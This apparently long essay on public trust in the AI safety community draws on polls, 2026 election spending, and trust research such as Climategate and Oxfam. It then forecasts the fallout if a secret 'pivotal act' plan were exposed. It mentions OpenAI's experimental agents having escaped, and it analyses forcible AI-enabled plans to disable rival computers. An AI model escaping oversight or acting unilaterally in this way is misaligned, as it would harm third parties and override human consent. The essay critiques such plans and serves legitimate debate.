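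Conservatives could therefore be the one large group on whom the attacks worked. They were as worried as liberals in 2023 and did not become more worried when liberals did. That same September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks from AI very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But President Trump opposed slowing AI down, and many of his supporters may have followed him without hearing about Bankman-Fried or effective altruism. Liberals may also have become more suspicious of AI because Trump favoured it.

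### Whom the public distrusts

Pollsters often ask about the people who run AI companies but rarely about the people who warn against AI. On 13 November 2026, for instance, YouGov asked how trustworthy people rate "the leaders of major AI companies" (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). There is no comparable poll about safety researchers and campaigners, and few Americans could name any of them.

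Public trust in the AI industry itself is very low. A Quinnipiac University poll found in September that 74% of adults had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders, while 3% had a lot. In Gallup (2026), 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. The figure was even lower in 2023 and 2024, so low trust was not new.

Sam Altman won his fight with OpenAI's board, but most young people don't trust him. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC poll in which 69% of people aged 18 to 34 did not trust him to act responsibly on AI. The directors' complaints about his honesty probably explain little of this, since the results for Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were almost the same. Only 35% trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who did best of the nine executives in the poll.

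These results complicate any claim that distrust of people in AI reduces belief in the danger of AI. Someone who distrusts Altman may become more afraid of what his company is building. Safety campaigners might benefit from that distrust, unless the public sees them as part of the same industry.

### The 2026 elections

Elections show whether voters will act on what they tell pollsters, and whether supporting AI safety hurts a politician. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed AI regulation, began with more than $100 million in commitments and hoped to make politicians afraid of the subject.

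Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety laws and an early target of the super PAC Leading the Future, lost the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan to Micah Lasher after heavy spending on both sides. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put the super PAC's spending against him at $8.2 million, more than a quarter of everything it had spent by mid-October. But Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Voters had chosen between two supporters of regulation, so the result is weak evidence of how they viewed AI safety. It may still have frightened other politicians, who could see how much money opponents were willing to spend on one primary.

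By autumn the super PAC was struggling to raise money. It reported no new donations between July and September. Ron Conway, a technology investor and one of its first donors, regretted giving to it, according to a member of his staff. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation after employees objected. The super PAC still had over $20 million, but it was spending mostly on uncompetitive races. It also spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

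In 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated a safety-minded board. Three years later, enough of them objected to a campaign against AI regulation to make Brockman, the company's president, back down. They may not have changed their minds, since someone could want Altman to run the company and also want Congress to regulate it.

Meanwhile, groups favouring safety laws had more to spend. One, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million of spending. Public First, which Anthropic had backed, gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047. Some of the other money came from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. These sums show that part of the industry favoured regulation, but they are poor evidence of support among ordinary voters. Hashim and Irwin were not wholly detached observers, because they write for Transformer, a newsletter whose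 reporting had, by their own account, contributed to the backlash at OpenAI.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A Democrat backed by safety money may have won because it was a good year for Democrats. But the elections do show that supporting AI safety was not the serious handicap that Leading the Future had tried to make it.

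### Why concern grew while its advocates were under attack

One explanation is that the public never knew the advocates. Only 1 to 2% of adults could explain what effective altruism was, so an attack on it could not change many people's beliefs. Support for new laws also did not depend much on the advocates' credibility. Engagious (2026), which tested AI messages on the public, found that respondents supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The ideas it tested included a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and tighter export controls on AI chips.

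Low awareness of the scandals explains well why they did so little damage, but it can't explain why concern about AI grew. People also had more experience of AI itself. The share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The polls of September 2026 followed the escape of OpenAI's experimental agents and weeks of warnings about rogue AI, which made loss of control easier to imagine than written arguments had.

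But fear for jobs did not always rise with fear of extinction. YouGov found that the share of workers expecting AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while concern about extinction was rising. Despite the events of summer 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also changed little between March and September 2026, when it was 53%. The public's fears overlap only partly with those of the AI safety community. Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

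Liberals and conservatives also lived through the same events but drew different conclusions. If AI's progress alone had driven concern, conservatives should have become more worried too. This makes it more likely that concern depended partly on who interpreted the events for each group.

By 2026 senators and chief executives were issuing warnings that had once come mainly from Yudkowsky and a few researchers. Engagious tested whether such warnings persuade people by telling them, in its first round of messages, that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not. That matches the pattern in YouGov's polls, though Engagious was testing the immediate effect of a message and not what had changed people's minds over three years.

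People can believe a warning from someone they distrust if it goes against his interests, as they might believe a tobacco executive who admitted that cigarettes kill. This may explain how warnings from such unpopular men could persuade people. Conservatives, however, may have seen the warnings as self-serving, since commentators on the right had been telling them that AI companies exaggerated the danger to get favourable regulation.

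Concern about AI probably grew mainly because people could see the technology progressing, with new advocates and party loyalty determining who saw it as a threat. The original advocates' disgrace did not get in the way because few people knew of them, but none of these factors would protect them from a scandal that made them famous.

### Where distrust did cost influence

The damage was greater among officials and technology executives, who knew who the AI safety community was. By September 2026 senior people in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism by name, and the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A past association with the movement had become a liability for anyone seeking a job in the administration or a meeting with it.

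The effect of this on policy is harder to judge. The administration had strong economic and strategic reasons to oppose regulation anyway. Trump rejected an international slowdown even though Altman and Amodei had just issued loud warnings of their own, so better-regarded advocates would probably have failed as well. Forlini also noted that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since officials began their campaign against the movement, which suggests that excluding effective altruists from government does not stop voters from worrying.

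Even within the US government, where some officials distrusted the AI safety community, there was still some action on AI risk. In October a new government group called the Super Intelligence Force met for the first time and commissioned a report on dangers that included losing control of AI models. It put Emil Michael, one of the Pentagon officials who had attacked effective altruism, in charge of setting up a system for reporting incidents. Safety researchers had long wanted such reporting, but Michael would now decide how it worked and whose advice to take.

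Technology executives made a similar distinction. Some repeated the community's warnings in public, but the directors with ties to effective altruism who once had the power to dismiss Altman did not regain their seats. When Conway and Brockman changed their minds about Leading the Future, safety advocates' opponents lost money, but the advocates gained no new power inside any company.

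## Do scandals in other fields follow the same pattern?

Three episodes in one small community cannot show whether trust in AI safety behaves unusually. The changes in trust that followed them might be common to most scandals, or might depend on details that will never recur. For comparison, psychologists have run experiments on damaged trust for decades, and pollsters have tracked trust through much larger scandals involving climate scientists and charities.

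### Losing trust and winning it

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is easier to lose than to win, which he called the asymmetry principle. He asked 103 college students to imagine 45 news stories about the management of a large nuclear power plant in their community and to rate how strongly each would affect their trust. Bad news, such as officials lying to the government, had much stronger effects than good news, such as a year without safety problems. The only good news that had a large effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down.

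Slovic thought bad news affects trust more than good news does, partly because it is more specific. An accident happens on a particular day, while good management mostly means that nothing goes wrong. He also thought that distrust sustains itself, because people avoid those they distrust and so never see evidence that might change their minds.

His test is also weaker because some of the events were more specific than others. A lie reveals more about a manager than a quiet year does, so the students may have responded to how informative the news was as well as to whether it was good or bad. They were also predicting how they would react to hypothetical events.

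Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) later ran two surveys about the nuclear power and food industries, and found that people's trust in an industry after news about it depended on both the kind of news and their initial trust. People who had distrusted the industry from the start still trusted it less than others did, even after good news. This shows that a single news story rarely replaces an established opinion, but not that these people had lost more trust, since they had less to begin with.

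### Dishonesty and incompetence

The asymmetry may even reverse when a breach concerns competence rather than integrity, and *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why. People treat one success as good evidence of skill and one failure as weak evidence against it, because a skilled accountant can have a bad day but an unskilled one cannot produce excellent work. They judge honesty the other way. Even a crooked accountant files plenty of honest returns, but people assume that an honest one never cheats, so one fraud can outweigh years of good conduct.

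To test what this means for repairing trust, Kim and colleagues asked 200 business students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter raised an allegation that the applicant, in her previous job, had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. In some versions she was accused of not knowing the tax rules, and in others of doing it deliberately. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

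An apology generally worked better when the applicant was accused of ignorance, and a denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. An apology confirms guilt but also promises improvement. The promise matters more if the fault was a lack of knowledge, because people can learn, but the confession matters more if the fault was dishonesty, because people doubt that a cheat will reform. The type of response affected how honest the applicant seemed, whether the students would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but it made no clear difference to how competent she seemed.

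In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that she was guilty or innocent. Being found innocent raised trust in her on every measure. She still did better by denying dishonesty and apologising for incompetence, even though the students now knew the truth. But when the board found her guilty of deliberate wrongdoing, students judged her about as harshly on most measures whether she had lied about it or confessed.

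Neither response fully restored trust. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the unproven allegation alone sharply lowered trust in the applicant. Trust ratings in the first experiment were higher than the pilot's ratings after the allegation, but still generally below the level before it.

People accused of something often refuse to discuss it, perhaps on legal advice or to protect a colleague. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, tested this response in two laboratory studies with participants from two countries. Refusing to confirm or deny an allegation was a poor choice whether the breach involved dishonesty or a mistake, even though it avoids both a confession and a possible lie. It doesn't reject a charge of dishonesty, as a denial would, or promise that a mistake won't happen again, as an apology would.

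All of these experiments involved strangers judging one person over a few minutes. They are better evidence of how people interpret an accusation than of how long a real organisation will suffer from one. They also show how much framing affects people's judgments, because the applicant had filed the same incorrect return in every version.

### Does a moral mission make the same act look worse?

In 2017, the psychologist Jillian Jordan and three colleagues studied why people dislike hypocrites. They found that condemning bad behaviour makes a person seem virtuous, even more effectively than claiming to behave well. Participants judged a hypocrite more harshly than someone who had simply lied about behaving well, but they did not object in the same way to someone who admitted doing what they condemned. The false impression of virtue bothered participants more than the gap between words and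 deeds.

Moral work can also earn people some leniency. In experiments published in 2010, Daniel Effron and Benoît Monin found that when a man had clearly committed sexual harassment, observers were more willing to excuse him if he had campaigned against teenage drug use, but not if he had campaigned against sexual harassment. When it was unclear whether someone had done wrong, either kind of good deed helped.

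The public also expects charities to live by their values. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, surveyed 2,059 adults for *Trust in Charities, 2018* (2018). Respondents rated the importance of a charity being "true to their values" at 8.5 out of 10, just behind being open about where money goes. Participants in focus groups for the Commission's *Public Trust in Charities 2026* (2026) criticised high pay for charity executives and thought that people committed to a cause should accept less than they would earn in business. Pay that is normal in business can therefore reduce trust in a charity even when no one has broken a rule.

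### The climate scientists' emails

In November 2009 someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in Britain and published more than 1,000 emails between climate scientists. Critics, who called the affair "Climategate", said a few of the emails proved that the scientists had exaggerated global warming and suppressed research they disagreed with. Later investigations cleared the scientists of manipulating the evidence, but by then newspapers and television around the world had covered the story.

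*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compared a survey of 2,164 American adults in autumn 2008 with one of 1,001 adults about a month after the Climategate story reached the mainstream press. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by 9 points, to 74%, and the share who believed that global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%.

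Only 29% of respondents had heard of the emails, and about a quarter had followed the story at all. Of those who had followed it, 53% said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43% said it had made no difference and 5% said it had raised their trust. In this group, 80% of conservatives reported less trust, compared with 9% of liberals. Political ideology and party accounted for 37% of the variation in lost trust, while sex, age, education, income and race together accounted for about 1%.

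The emails probably do not explain the whole decline. About 13% of adults said the story had lowered their trust, but some of them must have distrusted scientists already. To produce a 9-point fall, more than two thirds of that 13% would have had to switch from trusting scientists to distrusting them. The 13% may also overstate the emails' effect, because conservatives who had always doubted climate science could use the question to say so. Other polls had found belief in global warming falling months before the break-in, during a recession in which Americans worried more about their jobs.

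*Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, casts more doubt on whether the emails did lasting harm. It reports that 72% of Americans at least moderately trusted scientists' statements about the environment in 2006, and 74% did in 2020. In June 2010, about a third remembered hearing of Climategate, but 71% of those people could recall no details. Only 9% of Americans said the affair showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

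Two polls cited by Leiserowitz and colleagues, which used an identical question two weeks apart in 2009, found an 11% drop, which is hard to reconcile with the Stanford group's conclusion that trust never wavered. Figures from 2006 and 2020 could easily miss a temporary fall in between. The emails most likely caused a modest loss of trust, concentrated among people who already had political reasons to doubt the science, and the average later recovered.

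### Oxfam and other charities

Oxfam, a large British aid charity, was far better known to the public than any AI safety group, and the accusations against it were easy to understand. In February 2018 The Times published allegations that senior Oxfam staff in Haiti had paid earthquake survivors for sex in 2011. According to Democratic Audit's *How is Oxfam being held accountable over the Haiti scandal?* (2018), the newspaper also found that Oxfam had not told other aid agencies, so some of the men were able to work elsewhere.

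Oxfam's chief executive soon told Parliament that 7,000 people had cancelled their regular donations. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, cited an estimate that this was less than 2% of Oxfam's direct debit donors. In the Netherlands, Bekkers (2018) put the loss at 1,700 donors, or 0.5%. But these counts were too early. According to UK Fundraising's *Oxfam* (2019), Oxfam's fundraising director later said that her team had assumed in March that people had finished reacting, but reactions continued through April and May.

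Since 2005, the Charity Commission has asked people in England and Wales how much they trust charities in general. It changed from telephone to online interviews in 2018, but used both that year so it could compare the results.

| Year | Average trust in charities, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 6.7 (telephone) |
| 2016 | 5.7 (telephone) |
| 2018 | 5.7 (telephone), 5.5 (online) |
| 2020 | 6.2 (online) |
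| 2022 | 6.2 (online) |
| 2024 | 6.5 (online) |
| 2026 | 6.5 (online) |

The 2018 survey took place two weeks after The Times published its story. In the telephone interviews, which used the same method as in 2016, average trust had not changed. The large fall had come before 2016, when the press was reporting on other charities, including Kids Company and Age UK. The Oxfam scandal may therefore have kept trust low rather than lowering it further. A smaller survey by the consultancy nfpSynergy, reported by Sight Magazine, suggests that trust did fall again. In November 2017, 60% of respondents had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in charities, compared with 54% after the scandal. Both findings could be right if trust had begun to recover in 2017 and the scandal reversed the recovery.

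People gave much more negative answers when asked how their own trust had changed. In the 2018 survey, 45% said that their trust in charities had fallen over the past two years and 5% said it had risen. If each of these people's trust had changed by just half a point, the average would have dropped by 0.2, yet the telephone average did not move. Many respondents may have been recalling an older disappointment or expressing disgust at the news. The climate survey used the same kind of question, which is another reason to doubt the size of the effect it found.

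By 2020 trust had risen to 6.2. The 2026 score was 6.5, which roughly matches the 6.7 of 2014 if online interviews still produce slightly lower scores, as they did in 2018. Of the institutions and groups in the survey, only doctors scored higher. Trust thus took several years to recover from its low point of 2016 to 2018, but the recovery is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the asymmetry principle.

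The Commission's figures cannot show what restored trust, but an experiment in its 2018 report offers a clue. Researchers showed four groups different versions of a poster for an invented charity. When the poster simply asked for money, 38% of people trusted the charity. Mentioning the regulator raised this to 49%, and showing how the charity spent its donations raised it to 62%. Like Slovic's students, who were impressed by a citizens' board that could close the plant, these people trusted the charity more when they could see that someone was checking it or could check it themselves. The breakdown of spending also made people more likely to donate, but mentioning the regulator did not.

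### Where the AI episodes fit

Bankman-Fried's fraud was plainly an integrity violation, so the research predicts that people would not readily forgive him. The effective altruist leaders who had praised him faced complaints about both their honesty and their judgement. A law firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud, which addressed the charge of dishonesty, and findings of innocence helped a great deal in Kim's experiments. An admission of error and a credible promise to improve should work better for the complaint about judgement. The investigation did not address that complaint, which may be one reason it did so little to restore trust.

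Effective altruists' earlier opinions shaped their reactions, as Cvetkovich's surveys would suggest. Supporters of long-term causes had been more satisfied with the community before FTX failed, and they drew milder conclusions afterwards. The most engaged members fit this pattern less well, because they also started out highly satisfied but seem to have lost the most satisfaction over the following year. They had probably relied on the leaders more than other members, and a betrayal by colleagues may hurt in a way that an experiment with strangers cannot reproduce.

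The research is less informative about the TIME essay, because Yudkowsky was not hiding anything he had done. He was not a hypocrite in Jordan's sense, since he gave no false impression of himself. However, Kim and colleagues define integrity as following principles that the person judging finds acceptable. On that definition, someone completely honest can still lose trust over his integrity if he openly recommends something that others find abhorrent. Readers who thought he had argued clumsily were instead questioning his competence. As with the climate emails, people's reactions seem to have depended heavily on what they already believed about the danger.

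OpenAI's directors are the closest match. Critics suspected them both of hiding a plan to slow AI down and of not knowing how to run a company. The directors refused to explain themselves, a response that Ferrin and colleagues found works poorly against either kind of accusation. After a law firm and former executives supported the directors' stated reasons, people became more willing to believe the directors had been sincere, just as the students trusted the accountant more after a finding of innocence.

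But a failure of competence should also be easier to overcome, because one later success can outweigh it. Three of the four directors never had that chance because they lost their seats. The experiments also gave students nothing to lose by trusting the applicant, while OpenAI's employees had jobs and shares at stake, so even a psychologically sound response might not have saved the board.

The general public was already divided along political lines when the climate emails came out. In spring 2023, by contrast, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI might end humanity, so there was no comparable bloc of committed doubters whose views the TIME essay could reinforce. The AI safety community was also protected because few people knew of it. Oxfam lacked that protection because it was one of the first charities people thought of, but most of its donors still stayed.

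### When the innocent lose and when they gain

A scandal can hurt innocent groups if people judge them by association, or help them if people want a better alternative. Xu (2022), in *Spillovers in the Charitable Market*, looked for both effects in donations. Xu used news coverage to identify sudden damage to a charity's reputation, then found similar charities by comparing their mission statements. On balance, bad news about one charity increased donations to similar ones. Grouping charities by broad sector hid this effect, which suggests that donors wanted another organisation doing the same specific work.

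Some donors do withhold gifts from charities that weren't involved in a scandal. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported on a survey of more than 3,100 people in the United States and Canada. Nearly 39% of those who had cut their giving to a charity over a sexual-harassment allegation also withheld a planned gift from a similar charity with a better reputation. Xu could still be right, because similar charities gain overall if the remaining donors redirect enough money to them. The survey also relied on people's descriptions of their own behaviour, while Xu studied donations.

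The Oxfam scandal did more harm to charities that people already saw as similar to Oxfam. According to Sight Magazine, nfpSynergy found that the damage fell mainly on aid and development agencies, which were already less trusted, and did not extend to charities in other fields. But not all of this damage spilled over from Oxfam, because reporters soon found allegations against other organisations, including Save the Children.

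In experiments with consumer brands, the marketing researchers Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout found in 2006 that a scandal was more likely to spread to an innocent competitor when the guilty brand was typical of its category, and when the competitor shared the trait that had caused the scandal. Denying involvement helped an innocent brand if customers already suspected it, but could make them suspicious if they didn't.

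What people blame therefore matters as much as whom they blame. Bekkers argued that donors who expect any charity to attract a few bad workers will see a scandal as a failure of quality control. A charity with visibly better controls can then benefit from the comparison. If donors instead blame something that all the charities share, such as their principles or their source of money, better controls will not help much. This would explain why critics of effective altruism have worked so hard to present Bankman-Fried as a product of its ideas. The movement's other members share the fault if those ideas led him to commit fraud, but not if he was simply a thief.

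An innocent group can gain only from people who still want what the disgraced group offered. A donor who wants to help earthquake survivors has to give to someone, so another agency can receive the money Oxfam loses. A donor already convinced that AI is dangerous can likewise move her money from an effective altruist fund to a safety organisation with no ties to it. But a legislator who has never been sure about the danger doesn't need to replace the disgraced group, and may find it easier to drop the subject.

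## What would happen to trust if a secret unilateral plan came to light?

No secret plan to stop everyone else from building advanced AI has yet come to light. But the AI safety community has long argued about such plans, and much of that argument concerns trust. Together, the argument and the three episodes allow a rough forecast of how discovering such a plan would affect trust.

### Why anyone would plan a pivotal act

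Arbital's *Pivotal act*, which sets out Yudkowsky's use of the term, defines it broadly as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer would not count, because companies would go on building more powerful AI afterwards. The page compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which a few aces stand for superintelligent systems. A card that stops anyone from ever drawing an ace changes the whole game, while a card that slows the dealer by 1% changes little.

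Some of the acts it lists would harm nobody. In one, an AI scans the brains of 50 researchers and runs the copies 10,000 times faster than a living brain, giving them nearly two centuries to work on alignment every week. But another act on the list is to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, with only "acceptable amounts of collateral damage". Forcible acts like this one are what would lose the planners other people's trust.

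Yudkowsky thought no weak, harmless AI could do the job, so the planners would need a system that could kill everyone if it went wrong. He thought alignment was so difficult that he would accept an AI that could do the job if its chance of killing over a billion people was below 50%. He meant to show how little he was asking for. The figure makes sense if the alternative is that everybody dies, but it would look monstrous in a leaked planning document.

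His colleague Nate Soares answered the objection that a few people should not control everyone's future. He would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration, but since there wasn't one, he argued that whoever could prevent the catastrophe had to do so, and then hand the important decisions back to a process that left humanity free to change its mind. This is probably the best moral defence of a pivotal act, but everyone else would have to trust that people who had just taken control in secret would give it up.

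Both men now campaign instead for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which became the first objective of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's new strategy in 2023. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky counts only an effective treaty as political success. But other people can still accept his 2022 premises and reach the older conclusion.

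### The harm done by intending one

In *Pivotal act intentions*, Andrew Critch accepted that a reckless competitor would probably build an unsafe AI, but denied that the first careful group must therefore stop the others itself. He argued that before the group had an AI capable of stopping them, it would probably have developed other startling capabilities. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

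Critch also argued that the intention does harm long before anyone attempts the act. The group has to hire people who will tolerate its hostility towards the rest of the world, and such people make poor partners for other institutions. As the team grows, its members no longer all know one another, and they start to suspect that recruits with conventional opinions might betray the plan. Once a powerful AI is ready, the group feels pressure to use it before competitors can interfere. By then, former employees have told people at other companies what the group intends, and staff there fear for their property and even their physical safety. Those companies race harder and take more risks, which makes the original danger worse.

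Critch had no data to test this prediction, but later events support the part about leaks. Fortune (2026) noted that several researchers had publicly resigned from AI companies in recent years, warning of catastrophe. Researchers willing to do that over lawful work would be unlikely to keep a crime secret.

Suppose 50 people know of a plan and each has a 1% chance per year of revealing it. The chance that the plan stays secret for three years is 0.99 to the power of 150, or 22%. If only five people know, the chance is 86%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a large project would probably come to light before it could succeed, while a handful of people with a capable AI doing most of the work might not be caught in time.

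Two months after his first essay, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). Several states and companies would each carry out part of a protective scheme, such as a network of devices that could use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any computers running a rogue AI. The scheme would alarm people less because no single institution would control it. Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Another reader suspected that the devices would in practice be missiles, and wondered what would happen if the rogue AI was in China or Russia.

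Yudkowsky was right that Critch's scheme also involved force. But trust depends a great deal on whether other people can see a plan, object to it and refuse to take part, and they can't do any of these things if the plan is secret.

Critch's readers raised a more practical objection. Many supporters of pivotal acts thought these had little chance of success, but that regulation had even less. As one reader put it, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives as well as staff signed the July letter asking the US government for help with a slowdown. These signatories are roughly the broad coalition that Critch had hoped for. But *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes the Treasury's answer that America could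 not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

### Why outsiders would believe the worst

Many outsiders already suspect the AI safety community of wanting power. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, tried to explain why in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024). He called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its actions tend to increase its power whatever its members intend. Members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, favour people who share their concerns for jobs, and try to keep some research and models from being released. Other advocacy groups do similar things, but Ngo thought this community did them more because it cares so much about results and expects the rest of the world to act too late.

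Outsiders cannot see motives, so they often judge a proposal by who would gain power from it. Ngo considered this a reasonable defence, because people routinely invent good reasons for self-interested acts. He recommended that safety advocates inform the public and work to prevent concentrations of power. He also warned them against believing that their job was to "ensure" a good outcome. Someone who believes this will try to control anybody who might spoil the plan, and will take their resistance as proof that more control is needed. A secret pivotal act would be the most extreme way of acting on that belief.

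One reader later decided that Ngo's advice had been nearly irrelevant, reasoning that AI safety was bound to divide Americans along party lines once it became prominent, however cooperatively its advocates behaved. The gap that has opened between liberals and conservatives since 2023 is consistent with this view. But a secret plan would do more damage in a divided country, because one party would already be inclined to believe that such plans were typical.

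Even Anthropic, the most influential safety-minded company, had little goodwill to spare. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described its strained relations with software developers, policymakers and business partners.

### When many people can act alone

The planners would presumably say that they had meant well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why that would not be much reassurance. When several people could each take a drastic step alone, each will estimate its value with some error, even if they all want what is best for everyone. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably realise it, but it will still happen if one person badly overestimates its value. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, remarking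 that a few "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The mathematics is simple. Let V be the true value of the step, N the number of people able to take it, and F the cumulative distribution of their errors. If V is negative, the probability that at least one of them wrongly thinks the step worthwhile is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then F(1) is about 0.84, so a single person would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The probability that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action.

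The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. Members of the AI safety community read the same forums and share many assumptions, so their mistakes probably overlap. This makes it less likely that one of them will go wrong alone, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

Bostrom and colleagues advise anyone in this position to be more cautious the more people could have acted. In one version of their model, a person should act only if the estimated value of acting exceeds 0.54 when two people could act, and 1 when four could. Other remedies are to share information, hold a vote or defer to existing laws. They also consider whether the vote should include everyone affected as well as those able to act. A secret plan would give no vote to the people whose computers it would destroy.

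The unilateralist's curse also applies to AI companies. If ten companies can build a superintelligence, the one that most underestimates the danger may decide for everybody. A supporter of pivotal acts could argue that a saboteur would only be preventing that company's mistake. But if ten groups could sabotage the companies, the one that most overestimates the benefits of sabotage will probably move first, and it may also be wrong about whether it can control the AI it plans to use.

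*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not support so much caution, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them would presumably have disapproved. But Ellsberg is a poor precedent for secret sabotage, because he gave the public information and left others to decide what to do about it.

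### The plan beside the three episodes

| | FTX | TIME essay | OpenAI dismissal | Secret unilateral plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acted** | A company's founder and some colleagues | One writer | Four directors | A small group, perhaps inside an AI company |
| **Secrecy** | Hidden until the collapse | None | Hidden until the announcement | Hidden for as long as possible |
| **Consent** | Customers had not agreed to the use of their money | Governments would agree, but countries outside the treaty would not | Staff and Microsoft had no say | The owners of the targeted computers would not agree |
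| **Legality** | Criminal | Legal to publish, though the strikes might be unlawful | Within the board's powers | Criminal, and across borders possibly an act of war |
| **Harm to outsiders** | Customers lost about $8 billion | None directly | Investors and staff feared large losses | Destroyed property, and danger to people who rely on it |
| **Reasons given** | False assurances | Explained at length | One vague phrase | Probably none until exposure |

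None of the three episodes combines all the damaging features of a secret plan, though FTX comes closest. Each episode also had a defense that limited the damage. After FTX, members could separate the fraud from the movement's principles. Yudkowsky could point out that he had been open, and OpenAI's directors could say that they had acted within their powers. Saboteurs could use none of these defenses, because they would have acted secretly and illegally, on the basis of a published argument about AI risk.

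### How far the blame would spread

How much blame would fall on innocent members depends on what outsiders think the plan reveals about them. Consider an invented example. An observer starts by giving 5% to the view that the AI safety community as a whole condones secret action for the greater good. She thinks that if it does, there is a 30% chance that someone will expose a plan for a pivotal act, and that if it doesn't, the chance is only 1%. When she learns of such a plan, Bayes' rule gives her new estimate:

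(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 61%

A donor's fraud might cost far more money, but it would be much weaker evidence about everyone else. Fraud happens wherever there is money, so she might put the chance of one at 3% if the community condones secret action and 1% if it does not. Her estimate that the community condones secret action would then rise from 5% to only 14%.

The result depends heavily on the 1%. If she thinks any movement convinced of imminent extinction has a 10% chance of producing a few saboteurs, even if its members overwhelmingly reject them, the plan would also raise her estimate to only 14%. Innocent members would therefore try to persuade people that the planners were a fringe. Critics would reply by quoting Critch on the dozen or more people who had seriously advocated such acts.

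Members' actions before the exposure would be stronger evidence than their statements afterwards. Suppose another member of the community reported the plan, and the observer thinks this is three times as likely if the community rejects secret action as if it condones it. Her estimate of the probability that the community condones secret action would fall from 61% to 34%. A condemnation after the arrests would barely change that estimate, since guilty and innocent organisations would both issue one.

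### How critics recast an open proposal

An antitrust suit in September 2026 showed how quickly people can treat even public talk of a slowdown as a conspiracy. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run or chair three of Anthropic's main competitors, publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, lawyers for four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to restrain competition and that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They trace the alleged coordination back to the July staff statement.

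Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman said the work did not need to wait for an exemption. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had already said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies, and President Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy".

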